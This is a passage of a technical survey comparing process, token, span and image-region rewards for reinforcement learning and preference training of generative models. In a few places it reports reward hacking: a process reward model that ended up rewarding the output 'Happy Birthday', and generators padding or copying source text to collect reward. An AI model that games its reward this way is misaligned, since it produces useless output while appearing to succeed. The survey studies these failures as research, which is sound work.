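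The second expression comes from adding up the token rewards from $t$ onwards. The two differ only by $v_\phi(y)$, a single score for the whole solution that is the same at every token. Yet Cui and colleagues found that the reward version worked much better than the baseline version. Since both versions contain the same token-level differences, the advantage must come from the additional whole-output score.

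*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced this kind of reward and found that training the reward model on step labels brought no further improvement. PRIME needs outcomes that are either right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the approach to agents by learning from pairs of whole trajectories and giving each action its own reward.

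### Sampling step values during training

A developer can make new estimates of the chance of success while the generator trains, instead of training a reward model. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) samples nine continuations from the current generator after each step. It uses the change in their success rate as the advantage for all tokens in the step, so the update would use the last column of the worked example directly.

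In VinePPO, the generator is its own prover, so by Setlur and colleagues' argument the average update is the same as with outcome rewards. VinePPO makes each update less noisy without changing the goal, and gives the model no new way to earn reward through padding or other tricks. Random errors in its estimates don't bias the update, however few continuations the developer samples.

The comparison was with PPO, whose value network is supposed to supply the same estimates. Kazemnejad and colleagues asked the network to pick the best of five possible next steps, and for most of training it did little better than chance. More accurate estimates paid for themselves in their experiments:

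| Generator | Time per training step, relative to PPO | Steps to match PPO's best accuracy | Total time to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | Up to 5 times as long | 9 times fewer | 3 times less |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | Up to 2 times as long | 2.8 times fewer | 1.5 times less |

These generators wrote fairly short solutions, and results are less favourable for models that reason at length. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention as a Compass*, tested TreeRL, which samples extra branches from selected points in a solution and derives step values from the branches' success rates. On a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, TreeRL averaged 55.1% over six mathematics benchmarks, while GRPO reached 55.0% in 20% less time. TreeRL samples only two branches at each of a few points, so its step values are probably noisy.

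Liu and colleagues then moved the branching points to early steps that receive a lot of attention from later parts of the solution. This alone raised the average to 56.3%. Their full method, which also skips problems that are too easy and fills each batch with useful samples, reached 57.2% and took 16% longer than GRPO. GRPO was run without those two additions, so the method's 2.2-point lead over it overstates the benefit of step values.

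### DeepSeek-R1 and the preference for outcome rewards

DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model released in January 2025, made reinforcement learning on checkable final answers the standard approach. Its developers listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts, as Cheng and colleagues note. Cui and colleagues describe three obstacles to using step rewards at scale, and report that DeepSeek's team had come to similar conclusions:

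- Reasoning doesn't divide naturally into steps, and it is often unclear whether a step is correct. A wrong attempt can still be useful if it rules out an approach.
- The reward model has to keep up with the generator to prevent reward hacking, which would mean labelling the steps of new solutions throughout training.
- Training a separate reward model adds cost before reinforcement learning has even started.

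The experiments above give the clearest evidence for the second obstacle. Cheng and colleagues' fixed reward model led to reward hacking in every run without known answers, and Cui and colleagues' reward model became less accurate during training. PRIME and VinePPO avoid all three obstacles, but only by deriving their step values from final answers, so they are alternatives to step labelling more than evidence for it.

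According to Cui and colleagues, the leading models in February 2025 relied mainly on checkable outcomes and had made no significant progress with step rewards. Most research on reinforcement learning with checkable rewards still scored only the final answer in 2026, according to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026).

### A 2026 comparison on grade-school problems

Palandye and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K with five different rewards. Their process reward is the share of steps whose calculation matches one in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

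| Reward | Accuracy on 1,319 test problems |
|---|---|
| Process only | 63.73% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.40% |
| Outcome only | 53.75% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.30% |
| No training, direct answers | 33.13% |

The 10-point lead for the process reward may not come only from finer feedback, because the process reward also uses the intermediate results in the reference solutions, while the outcome reward uses only the final answers. A developer with full reference solutions could also train the model to imitate them, which Palandye and colleagues didn't test.

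The process reward is the fraction of steps in a solution that match. GRPO turns this single number into an advantage that it applies equally to every token, so the reward isn't localised to individual steps. The experiment therefore compares partial credit with all-or-nothing grading. Partial credit helps when a model fails often, because under all-or-nothing grading GRPO gets no signal from a group of solutions that are all wrong or all right. With five solutions per problem and a 33% success rate on every problem, about 14% of groups would give no signal. The real share was probably higher at the start, since some problems are much harder than others.

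Palandye and colleagues ran each condition only once. Chance in the choice of test problems can't explain a 10-point gap, but another training run might give a different gap. Oddly, the 10% process mixture did worse than either pure reward. This could reflect conflicting signals, as they suggest, or variation between runs.

The paper's table contradicts the abstract's claim that process-only training produced more valid steps and solutions closer to the reference length. On a sample of 45 problems, 22% of the process-only model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for outcome-only training, a difference of about eight solutions. The process-only solutions also deviated more from the reference length, by 6.5 steps compared with 3.6, despite the length penalty. The mixture with 90% process reward produced the highest share of well-formed solutions, 60%.

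### Why a good selector can be a bad training signal

A process reward model can be good at choosing among finished answers and still cause problems in training. Cheng and colleagues built one that reached 62.6% accuracy when choosing among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. But when it was the only source of reward in training, it ended up rewarding the irrelevant output "Happy Birthday".

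Training on a grader's scores can shift the outputs further than using the scores to select among samples. Choosing the best of $N$ samples makes any particular output at most $N$ times as likely. If the generator writes a worthless reply with a high score once in a million attempts, choosing from 64 samples will return that reply at most 64 times in a million. Training has no such limit, and can make the same reply the usual one. A grader used for training therefore has to be reliable on outputs that the generator rarely produces at first. Tests on existing solutions, such as ProcessBench or best-of-N selection, don't measure this. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that developers should judge process reward models by their effect on the generator's training.

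For mathematics and code with checkable answers, outcome rewards are the sensible starting point. Step values sampled during training are the safest addition because they leave the goal unchanged. A developer should still compare them with outcome-only training for the same total computing time. A separate process reward model is more attractive when only some problems have known answers, as in the PURE mixture, or when the generator fails so often that final answers provide little signal. Even then, the experiments support keeping some outcome checks in the reward and not summing raw step scores.

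## Scoring tokens and spans of text

Most writing cannot be checked against an answer key, but readers can often point to specific faults, such as a false date or an unnecessary paragraph in a largely correct answer. The first experiments with localised rewards for such text relied on people to mark these faults. Later methods calculate a reward for every token from ordinary whole-output labels, which is cheaper, but it is less clear where the extra detail comes from.

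### People marking errors in answers

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, collected feedback on about 2,800 paragraph-length answers that a small language model had written from supplied passages. Workers marked three kinds of error, each with its own unit:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, for each sub-sentence (a stretch between commas or semicolons)
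- false or unverifiable facts, for each sentence
- missing information, for the whole answer

Wu and colleagues chose these units because two workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one.

A separate reward model learned to detect each kind of error. Let $T_j^k$ be the last token of segment $j$ for error type $k$. The reward at token $t$ is then

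$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The relevance and fact models give +1 to a segment without errors and −1 to one with errors, and the weights $w_k$ set how much each kind of error counts. PPO then trains the generator on these rewards.

The same workers also picked the better of two answers, and Wu and colleagues trained a second generator on one whole-output reward for comparison. Fine-grained training led to fewer false statements and less irrelevant text. In a test on 200 questions, people found the fine-grained model's answers more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%. The difference in overall quality was smaller, with people preferring the fine-grained model's answer 30.5% of the time and the other model's 24.5%. This is about 61 wins to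 49, which could easily be chance.

The fact model misclassified 22% of sentences, and the relevance model misclassified 30% of sub-sentences. By the earlier calculation for good/bad rewards, the highest tolerable error rate for an answer with five equal parts is 28%, so the fact model would be within the limit and the relevance model slightly over it. But that calculation assumed a perfect whole-output reward, and the whole-output reward model here agreed with people's choices only 57% of the time.

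Rewarding every error-free segment also encourages padding, as summing step scores did in mathematics. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens because the generator copied long stretches of the source passages.

The question-answering experiment changed both the unit of feedback and the kinds of error, so it can't show which change helped. A second experiment, on reducing toxic language, changed only the unit. An existing toxicity classifier scored either the finished text or the text after each sentence. In the sentence-level version, each sentence's reward was the fall in toxicity it caused. These rewards add up to the starting toxicity minus the final toxicity, so both versions rank finished texts the same way. Wu and colleagues sampled four outputs per prompt and took the highest toxicity score from each set. The average of these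 scores was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after whole-output training and 0.081 after sentence-level training. The sentence-level version needed more calls to the classifier but no new labels.

### Marked spans as instructions for rewriting

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in 277 answers from Llama-3.1-8B and gave reasons. The same model then rewrote the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right. Each rewrite gave a new preference pair, with the revised answer preferred over the previous version.

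The table shows how people rated the resulting models on the Elo scale, where higher is better.

| Training pairs | Elo rating from human judges |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Two independent answers, ranked by a person | 1465 |
| Original answer and first rewrite | 1525 |
| Original answer and final rewrite | 1612 |
| Each version and the next | 1634 |

Training on one pair per answer, the original and the final version, produced nearly all of the gain over ranked answers. Including the intermediate steps added another 22 points, which was not statistically significant. The span marks therefore helped mainly by producing better answers to learn from, and a single label for each finished pair was enough to get most of the benefit.

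CH-Wang and colleagues also found negligible agreement between annotators on exact spans. Because annotators did not have to mark every fault, the researchers interpret the disagreement as people noticing different faults, and treat it as informative. But a developer who trained a token-level grader on these marks would not know whether an unmarked token was good or merely overlooked.

Training on the step-by-step pairs with standard DPO also sometimes made the model degenerate catastrophically, probably because the two answers in each pair were almost identical. The gap between their likelihoods can widen while both answers become less likely, as in the Diffusion-SDPO experiments. CH-Wang and colleagues therefore chose a different loss for most of their models.

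### Correcting descriptions of images

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people correct a model that answered questions about images and often described things that weren't there. Annotators rewrote only the false segments of about 1,400 answers. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments.

Each original and its correction form a preference pair. Yu and colleagues changed DPO so that corrected tokens count more. With $y_u$ for the unchanged tokens and $y_c$ for the corrected ones, the log-probability of an answer becomes

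$$\frac{1}{|y_u| + \gamma |y_c|}\Big[\sum_{t \in y_u} \log p_t + \gamma \sum_{t \in y_c} \log p_t\Big]$$

with $\gamma = 5$. Human raters then checked 146 answers from each model for hallucinations, meaning claims that the image doesn't support.

| Training | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Original model | 74.7% |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary questions about images | 65.1% |
| Also corrected pairs, with standard DPO | 57.5% |
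| Also corrected pairs, with extra weight on corrections | 55.5% |

The corrections clearly helped, but the extra weight made a difference of only about three answers. Standard DPO already concentrates on the corrections when the two texts are otherwise identical. Before the first correction, every token has the same probability in both answers, so its contributions cancel exactly. After it, the words are mostly the same but the preceding text differs, so their contributions cancel only roughly. Corrected pairs therefore remove most of the noise from the uncorrected parts before training starts. Yu and colleagues used 200 corrections to reach a hallucination rate that required roughly ten times as many ordinary comparisons from another dataset.

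*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) got better results without human corrections. It sampled several answers from the model being trained, and a second model split each answer into claims. A third model judged each claim by answering a yes-or-no question about it. The answer with fewer rejected claims became the preferred one, and DPO then trained the model on whole answers. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model mentioned an object that wasn't there in 10.1% of its image descriptions, compared with 28.5% after training the same model on the *RLHF-V* corrections.

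Judging claims separately mattered even though the final label covered the whole answer. In a related test, people agreed with 96.7% of the preference pairs built from claim judgements, but with only 66.7% of those built from one judgement per answer. A developer can therefore use fine-grained judgements to improve whole-output labels without changing the training method.

The source of the preferred text also matters. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) argues that DPO has trouble learning from text the model would rarely write, such as many human corrections, because the KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The paper's method first trains the model on both the original and the corrected answers, so that both become likely, and then applies DPO. With 4,800 examples, it reduced hallucinations more than the best earlier method did with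 16,000.

### The token rewards inside DPO

A developer with only whole-output labels can still calculate a number for every token. The implicit reward that DPO learns is already a sum over tokens:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Each term can serve as a token reward, which is how PRIME obtained its step rewards. To see what a term measures, recall that the best possible policy $\pi^*$ reweights the reference probability of each finished answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Define the value of an unfinished answer as

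$$V_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \mid x, y_{\le t}\big]$$

where the average runs over all the ways the reference model might finish it. Adding up the reweighted probabilities of all answers that begin with $y_{\le t}$, and dividing by the same sum for $y_{<t}$, gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = V_t - V_{t-1}$$

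The token reward is therefore how much adding that token changes the answer's prospects. It resembles the progress reward from the previous section, except that $V_t$ gives extra weight to better endings. A trained model only approximates $\pi^*$, so its token rewards are estimates.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", the answer is "It's Sydney." and $\beta$ is 0.1. For simplicity, we treat the answer as three tokens.

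| Token | Probability in reference | Probability after DPO | Token reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Sydney | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.139 |
| Full stop | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.012 |

The rewards sum to −0.127, and "Sydney" accounts for the whole penalty. But the DPO loss depends only on the sum. If "It's" had received −0.127 and the other tokens zero, the loss for this pair would have been the same. The model learns to penalize "Sydney" rather than "It's" only from other pairs, where "It's" also begins many preferred answers, or from what it had already learned about Australia. A word that appears mostly in rejected answers for some unrelated reason will also get a negative reward.

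### Spreading a reward model's score

Other methods divide a trained reward model's score among the tokens. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with two of these. One is ABC, which divides the score in proportion to the reward model's attention weights, which control how strongly the network draws on each token. A token can receive a lot of attention without having raised the score, so the weights only roughly indicate how much each token contributed.

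SCAR divides a reward model's score among the parts of a text using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Each part's share is the average amount the score rises when that part is added, taken over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose a reward model gives 0 to an empty answer, 0.2 to sentence A alone, 0.5 to sentence B alone and 1 to both. Sentence A adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its share is 0.35. Sentence B's share is 0.65. The shares always add up to the full score minus the score for an empty answer, and the parts share credit for what they achieve together. With $n$ parts there are $2^n$ combinations to score, so longer texts need approximations. The reward model must also score fragments unlike anything in its training data.

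Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, use the reward model's gradients. For each token, they estimate how much the score would change if the generator made that token more likely. Call this estimate $d_t$. An answer with $T$ tokens and advantage $A$ then has token advantages

$$A_t = A \cdot T\, \frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{A d_k/\tau}}$$

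The temperature $\tau$ limits how unequal the weights become. In a three-token answer with $d = (0, 1, 0)$ and $\tau = 1$, an advantage of +1 becomes 0.64, 1.73 and 0.64 for the three tokens. An advantage of −1 becomes −1.27, −0.47 and −1.27, so a helpful token in a bad answer is penalised less than its neighbours. The method still lowers that token's probability, because it divides the whole-output advantage among the tokens without changing its sign. Hu and colleagues report higher average scores than GRPO for two model families, each tested from both a lightly tuned base model and an instruction-tuned one.

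### Reward models that score unfinished answers

Standard reward models are trained only on the score they output at the last token, so their scores at earlier tokens may be meaningless. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested this by using reward models to predict which of two answers was better from the first half of each. A standard model based on Qwen3-4B was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 90% when given the full answers.

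Nikulkov's remedy is to make the score at each token predict the final score. With $r_k$ for the score after token $k$ and $K$ for the last token, training adds two penalties to the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\sum_{k<K} \big(r_k - r_K\big)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k<K} \big(r_k - r_{k+1}\big)^2$$

The first penalty pulls every intermediate score towards the final one, and the second pulls it towards the next one. Both adjust only the earlier score, which keeps the final score from shifting towards the intermediate ones. The best prediction halfway through an answer is then the average final score over the ways such answers usually continue.

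The table shows how often different reward models, trained on the same preference data, identified the better answer.

| Reward model | Qwen3-4B, half / full answers | Qwen3-32B, half / full answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.4% / 90.3% | 60.1% / 93.5% |
| DPO log-ratios | 78.0% / 83.3% | 78.3% / 82.6% |
| Prefix-consistent | 78.1% / 89.7% | 88.9% / 93.6% |

DPO log-ratios give usable scores for half-finished answers, but are much less accurate for complete answers. The prefix-consistent model avoids most of this trade-off. In one example, it scored a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, and the score dropped sharply at the 10, then partly recovered as correct numbers followed.

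On ProcessBench, the benchmark for locating the first faulty step in a solution, a prefix-consistent model trained only on final-answer labels had an average F1 of 44.9. The best DPO-style model scored 43.2, and ABC's attention-based scores reached 24.7. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained on step labels scored 78.3, though it was about nine times as large.

### Whether token rewards add information

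DPO log-ratios, attention weights, Shapley values and prefix scores all come from the same whole-output labels, so they can't add evidence about people's preferences beyond what the labels and the pretrained model contain. They can still improve training by reducing the variance of the updates or by building in useful assumptions about which tokens matter.

Like VinePPO's sampled values, prefix scores mainly reduce the variance of updates, and accurate ones leave the average update unchanged. Suppose the expected reward is 0.6 before "Sydney" and 0.1 afterwards, and the finished answer scores 0.1. A whole-output advantage gives −0.5 to all three tokens of "It's Sydney." Scoring each token by the change in expected reward instead gives 0, −0.5 and 0, so the harmless tokens are no longer penalized.

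Nikulkov's reinforcement learning experiments fit this account, because better token scores made training more efficient without teaching the generator more about what people want. Replacing PPO's value network with a prefix-consistent reward model reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, and the generator ended up about equally good.

Allocation maps depend more on assumptions. Multiplying a token's advantage by a weight generally changes the average update as well as its noise. If the weight is too low on a token that matters, the model learns less about it, and sampling more answers won't correct this. ABC's low ProcessBench score suggests that attention locates errors poorly. Gradients may work better, since Hu and colleagues report that their gains depended on which positions received which weights.

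The toxicity experiment is a partial exception. The classifier had been trained on millions of human annotations, and whole-output training used only one of its scores per text. Scoring the text after each sentence got more information from the same classifier, which is useful as long as the classifier is reliable on unfinished text.

### When token signals fail

*ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) examines token weights under LoRA, a common method that saves memory by freezing the model and training small added matrices. Three popular weighting rules respectively favour tokens to which the model gave a low probability, tokens after which its predictions became more certain, and tokens whose probability has changed most since training began. The paper argues that LoRA changes the output probabilities so little that these weights stop reflecting what the model is learning. The weights may become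 nearly uniform or concentrate on a few arbitrary tokens.

To measure this, Lafuente-Mercado calculated the effective share of tokens. For weights $w_t$ that sum to 1 over $T$ tokens, it is

$$\frac{1}{T \sum_t w_t^2}$$

Equal weights give 100%. ARCA, the paper's alternative, weights each token by how far the added matrices move the model's internal state there.

| Weighting | Effective share of tokens | Accuracy with one answer | Solved in four attempts |
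|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100% | 62.0% | 67.5% |
| Increase in certainty | 7% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| ARCA | 33% | 59.0% | 68.0% |
| Change in probability | 6% | 56.5% | 67.0% |
| Unlikely tokens | 5% | 52.0% | 65.0% |

The three popular rules put most of the weight on a small fraction of tokens, which can discard most of the training signal. But none of the alternatives, including ARCA, beat equal weights on single-answer accuracy. The experiment was small, with one 1.7-billion-parameter model, one run per method and 200 mathematics problems, and only the 10-point deficit for unlikely tokens is large enough to distinguish from chance. Every run used LoRA, so the results don't show whether LoRA caused the weight to concentrate on so few tokens.

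Chen and colleagues argue for scoring mainly by sentence, because people tend to judge whether a claim is right or a refusal is appropriate, and a single token is often neither good nor bad on its own. Their method replaces each sentence with alternatives, measures how the reward model's score changes, and divides the score among the sentences accordingly. A small network then distributes each sentence's share over its tokens, within limits.

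The main benefit of the sentence-based method is stability. In a test run at about three times the usual learning rate, the average reward under ABC and SCAR fell below zero and stayed there for much of training, while the sentence-based method remained stable. This was a single illustrative run, but in other tests at high learning rates, models trained with token-only weighting also drifted further from the original model.

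The evidence on answer quality is weaker. On the main dataset, a reward model rated the sentence-based method's answers higher than those from ordinary whole-output training in 51.1% of comparisons and lower in 39.5%. The method was nearly even with SCAR, at 45.8% to 44.1%, and on some other datasets SCAR or ABC did better. Dividing the score among sentences added little at normal learning rates. When Chen and colleagues gave every sentence the same share and kept only the token weights, their method still beat whole-output training by 51.4% to 38.8%, compared with 53.3% to 38.3% for the full version.

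Each training step also took 21.2 seconds, compared with 11.7 for whole-output training, mostly because the reward model had to score the altered sentences. Both methods ran for the same number of steps, so the comparison doesn't show which would do better in the same amount of time.

### Checking claims against documents

Token rewards add information when a person or an automated checker assesses the parts of an output separately. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains models to answer questions from supplied documents. A separate language model extracts the factual claims in each answer, checks them against the documents, and marks the few tokens that make a claim false. In "revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", for example, it might mark only "11.4%".

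False tokens tend to be rare. In financial answers from an 8-billion-parameter model, they made up 2.8% of the text on average, but 95% of groups of eight sampled answers included at least one answer with a false claim. Penalizing the whole output would therefore mostly penalize text that was not false.

With $N^-$ false tokens and $N^+$ supported ones, BALTO sets the advantages to

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if token } t \text{ makes a claim false}\\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it belongs to a supported claim}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

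In an answer with 3 false tokens and 60 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.05, so gains and losses cancel. If an answer has no false claims, every token gets zero, which removes the incentive to add safe but useless facts.

The table shows results on the financial questions. The last column is the share of answers that kept enough of the information in the original model's answer.

| Reward | Answers without false claims | Answers that kept enough information |
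|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.6% | Reference |
| Whole-output reward: share of claims that are correct | 91.7% | 51.1% |
| BALTO | 92.5% | 57.9% |
| BALTO, penalties only | 78.2% | 36.1% |
| BALTO, +1 for every supported token | 49.6% | 77.4% |
| BALTO, penalty on the entire false claim | 82.4% | 46.8% |
| BALTO, 20% of false tokens missed | 87.5% | 55.7% |
| BALTO, 20% of supported tokens marked false | 76.5% | 43.4% |

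With penalties alone, the model left out useful content and still made more false claims than with the balanced version. With a fixed reward for supported tokens, it gave informative answers that were often wrong. Both token-level variants made false claims more often than the model trained with a whole-output reward from the same claim checker. Finer feedback can therefore make a model worse if the positive and negative rewards are out of balance.

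The best version of BALTO produced answers that were only slightly more faithful than those from the whole-output reward, but they kept more information. For a smaller model, faithfulness rose more, from 78.2% to 88.7%. Even so, a separate judge preferred the whole-output model's answers in 57.7% of comparisons.

Marking supported text as false did far more damage than missing false text, because there is much more supported text. If 3% of tokens are false and 50% are supported, missing a fifth of the false tokens loses the signal on 0.6% of the text, but mislabelling a fifth of the supported tokens wrongly penalises 10%, more than three times the share that is false. The real claim checker also makes this error. When people checked the claims it had flagged, 81% were unsupported and the rest were false alarms.

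In the BALTO experiments, penalising a whole claim worked worse than penalising only the tokens at fault, even though the checker needs the whole claim to judge whether it is true. This also complicates the case for larger units, because the best unit for judging text can be larger than the best unit for assigning the reward.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

On-policy distillation gives a signal at every token without any preference labels. The model in training, called the student, writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at the same point. The reward for token $t$ is

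$$r_t = \log \pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.40 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.08. On average, these rewards sum to minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, so training makes the student write more like the teacher. Because the student wrote the text, it gets feedback on its own mistakes, which it wouldn't get by copying the teacher's answers.

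The distillation reward has the same form as the DPO token reward, with the teacher in place of the trained model and the student in place of the reference. But it adds information that the student lacks, along with any errors the teacher makes. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared distillation with reinforcement learning for an 8-billion-parameter model. Distillation raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours. This saving in compute depends on already having a stronger teacher.

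## Scoring patches, objects and regions of an image

Images don't come divided into parts the way text is divided into words and sentences, so researchers must decide what counts as a piece before they can score it. They have used flaws that people mark by hand, patches on a fixed grid, and boxes around objects or words. Each piece then gets its own judgement, whereas methods such as *STAR* (2026) redistribute one score for the whole image.

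### Flaws marked by hand

For *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had people mark the flaws in about 18,000 generated images. The images in the resulting dataset, RichHF-18K, come from Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of human choices between images, most of them generated by versions of Stable Diffusion. Three raters examined each image. They clicked on anything implausible, such as a hand with six fingers, and separately on anything that didn't match the prompt. They also marked the words of the prompt that the image didn't depict correctly, and scored the image from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality.

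Clicking on a flaw is quicker than tracing its outline. Each click marks a disc with a radius of one-twentieth of the image's height, or about 0.8% of the area of a square image. Averaging the three raters' discs gives a heatmap that is brightest where all three marked a flaw.

Liang and colleagues then trained a model to predict the heatmaps and scores for new images. The predicted heatmaps had a correlation of 0.56 with the raters' heatmaps for implausible regions, but only 0.21 for mismatches with the prompt. Liang and colleagues suspect that the mismatch labels are noisier because it is often unclear where to click, such as when the prompt asks for a cat and the image has none.

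The model's most convincing use relied on its plausibility scores, without the heatmaps. Liang and colleagues generated eight images for each of about 12,600 prompts with Muse, a different type of generator from those that made the dataset's images. For each prompt, they kept the image with the highest predicted plausibility score if it passed a threshold, then fine-tuned Muse on the kept images. In a comparison on 100 new prompts, raters found the fine-tuned model's image more plausible 52% of the time and less plausible 17% of the time. Liang and colleagues used the heatmaps only to repair finished images, by marking regions for Muse to redraw, and left their use as a training reward to future work.

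### Heatmaps as a reward

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) took up that suggestion in *ImageDoctor*. They trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters on RichHF-18K. The model first lists boxes around suspected flaws, then writes out its reasoning, and finally produces four scores and two heatmaps.

ImageDoctor's scores match human scores much better than the earlier model's do, with an average correlation of 0.74 compared with 0.59. Its heatmaps are hardly better, at 0.57 compared with 0.56 for implausible regions and 0.23 compared with 0.21 for mismatches. Training a stronger model on this dataset therefore improved the scoring of whole images much more than the locating of flaws. Disagreement between raters may limit how good the heatmaps can get, and Guo and colleagues mention it as a reason for the weak mismatch heatmaps.

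To train a generator, they extend Flow-GRPO, the method that gives every part of an image the same advantage. Their version, DenseFlow-GRPO, adds a local reward from the heatmaps to the score $R_i$ of image $i$. At position $p$, the reward and advantage are

$$R_i(p) = R_i + R_i^{\text{loc}}(p), \qquad A_i(p) = \frac{R_i(p) - \mathrm{mean}_j\, R_j(p)}{\mathrm{std}_j\, R_j(p)}$$

where $j$ runs over all the images sampled for the same prompt. A robot with a good overall score can now receive a negative advantage on its malformed hand.

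Guo and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with several rewards and rated the results with three automatic measures. Higher is better for each.

| Training reward | ImageReward | CLIPScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.818 | 0.951 | 2.903 |
| Scores from Liang and colleagues' model | 0.879 | 0.944 | 2.921 |
| PickScore | 1.002 | 0.941 | 2.940 |
| ImageDoctor's scores | 1.029 | 0.956 | 2.960 |
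| ImageDoctor's scores and heatmaps | 1.100 | 0.969 | 3.000 |

The last two rows use the same reward model, so comparing them gives the fairest estimate of what the heatmaps add. Training on the scores alone raised ImageReward by 0.211, and the heatmaps added another 0.071, about a third of that gain. The abstract's claim of a 10% improvement over scalar rewards seems to use PickScore as the baseline. Compared with training on ImageDoctor's scores alone, the improvement in ImageReward is about 7%.

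Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location, because the heatmaps also add information about how flawed an image is. It lacks a control that averages each heatmap, adds the result to the image's score and applies that score evenly across the image. It also relies on automatic measures that score whole images, so it can't confirm that the flaws disappeared from the places the heatmaps marked.

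An inaccurate heatmap can still help if its errors are random, but the training data makes systematic errors plausible. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that RichHF-18K consists mostly of images from older generators, and they trained a newer model.

### Comparing the same thing across images

DenseFlow-GRPO compares the same position across images, although the images may show different things there. Suppose four robot images have equal overall scores. At one position, image B has a smeared digit with a local reward of −0.6, while the other three have clean sky with a local reward of 0. The digit gets an advantage of −1.73, and the sky in the other three images gets +0.58, which it would not have received if B's robot had stood further to the left. Over many groups, this mostly adds noise rather than consistently pushing the model in a wrong direction, but local rewards were used to reduce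 noise.

*Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem for lettering by comparing each requested piece of text with the same text in the other images. Suppose a poster needs a title and a subtitle. Image A has a perfect title and a malformed subtitle, while image B has a misspelled title and a perfect subtitle. If A scores better overall, a whole-image advantage reinforces its bad subtitle and penalises B's good one. Comparing the subtitles with each other instead penalises A's subtitle and reinforces B's.

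Their reward model, TextDART, finds each stretch of text in an image and transcribes it, with a special mark for malformed characters. It doesn't see the requested text, which might otherwise tempt it to read a garbled word as the intended one. The reward for a piece of text is

$$r = (1-w)\,s + w\,d$$

where $s$ falls with the number of edits needed to turn the transcription into the requested text, $d$ falls with the share of malformed characters, and $w$ sets the balance. The lettering reward in Flow-GRPO measured only the equivalent of $s$, so a smeared letter cost nothing as long as the recognition software could guess it.

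The training method, SCANNER, turns each comparison into an advantage for the latent cells that the text covers. It divides this advantage by the number of cells, so a small subtitle has as much total weight as a large title. If a requested word is missing, its reward is zero, and SCANNER can use the other images to infer where the word should have been. This partly addresses the absent-cat problem in RichHF-18K, though it probably works best when the images have similar layouts.

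Early in generation, the text has no settled location. SCANNER therefore begins with an advantage for the image's lettering as a whole and moves towards regional advantages as the noise falls:

$$A_k(p) = \omega_k\, A^{\text{whole}} + (1-\omega_k)\, A^{\text{region}}(p)$$

The weight $\omega_k$ falls from 1 at the noisiest trained step to 0 at the least noisy one. Hu and colleagues report that their method had the best text accuracy and character quality among those they compared. But their Flow-GRPO baselines used other reward models, so a lead over them combines the benefits of a better reward model and regional credit.

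### PatchDPO

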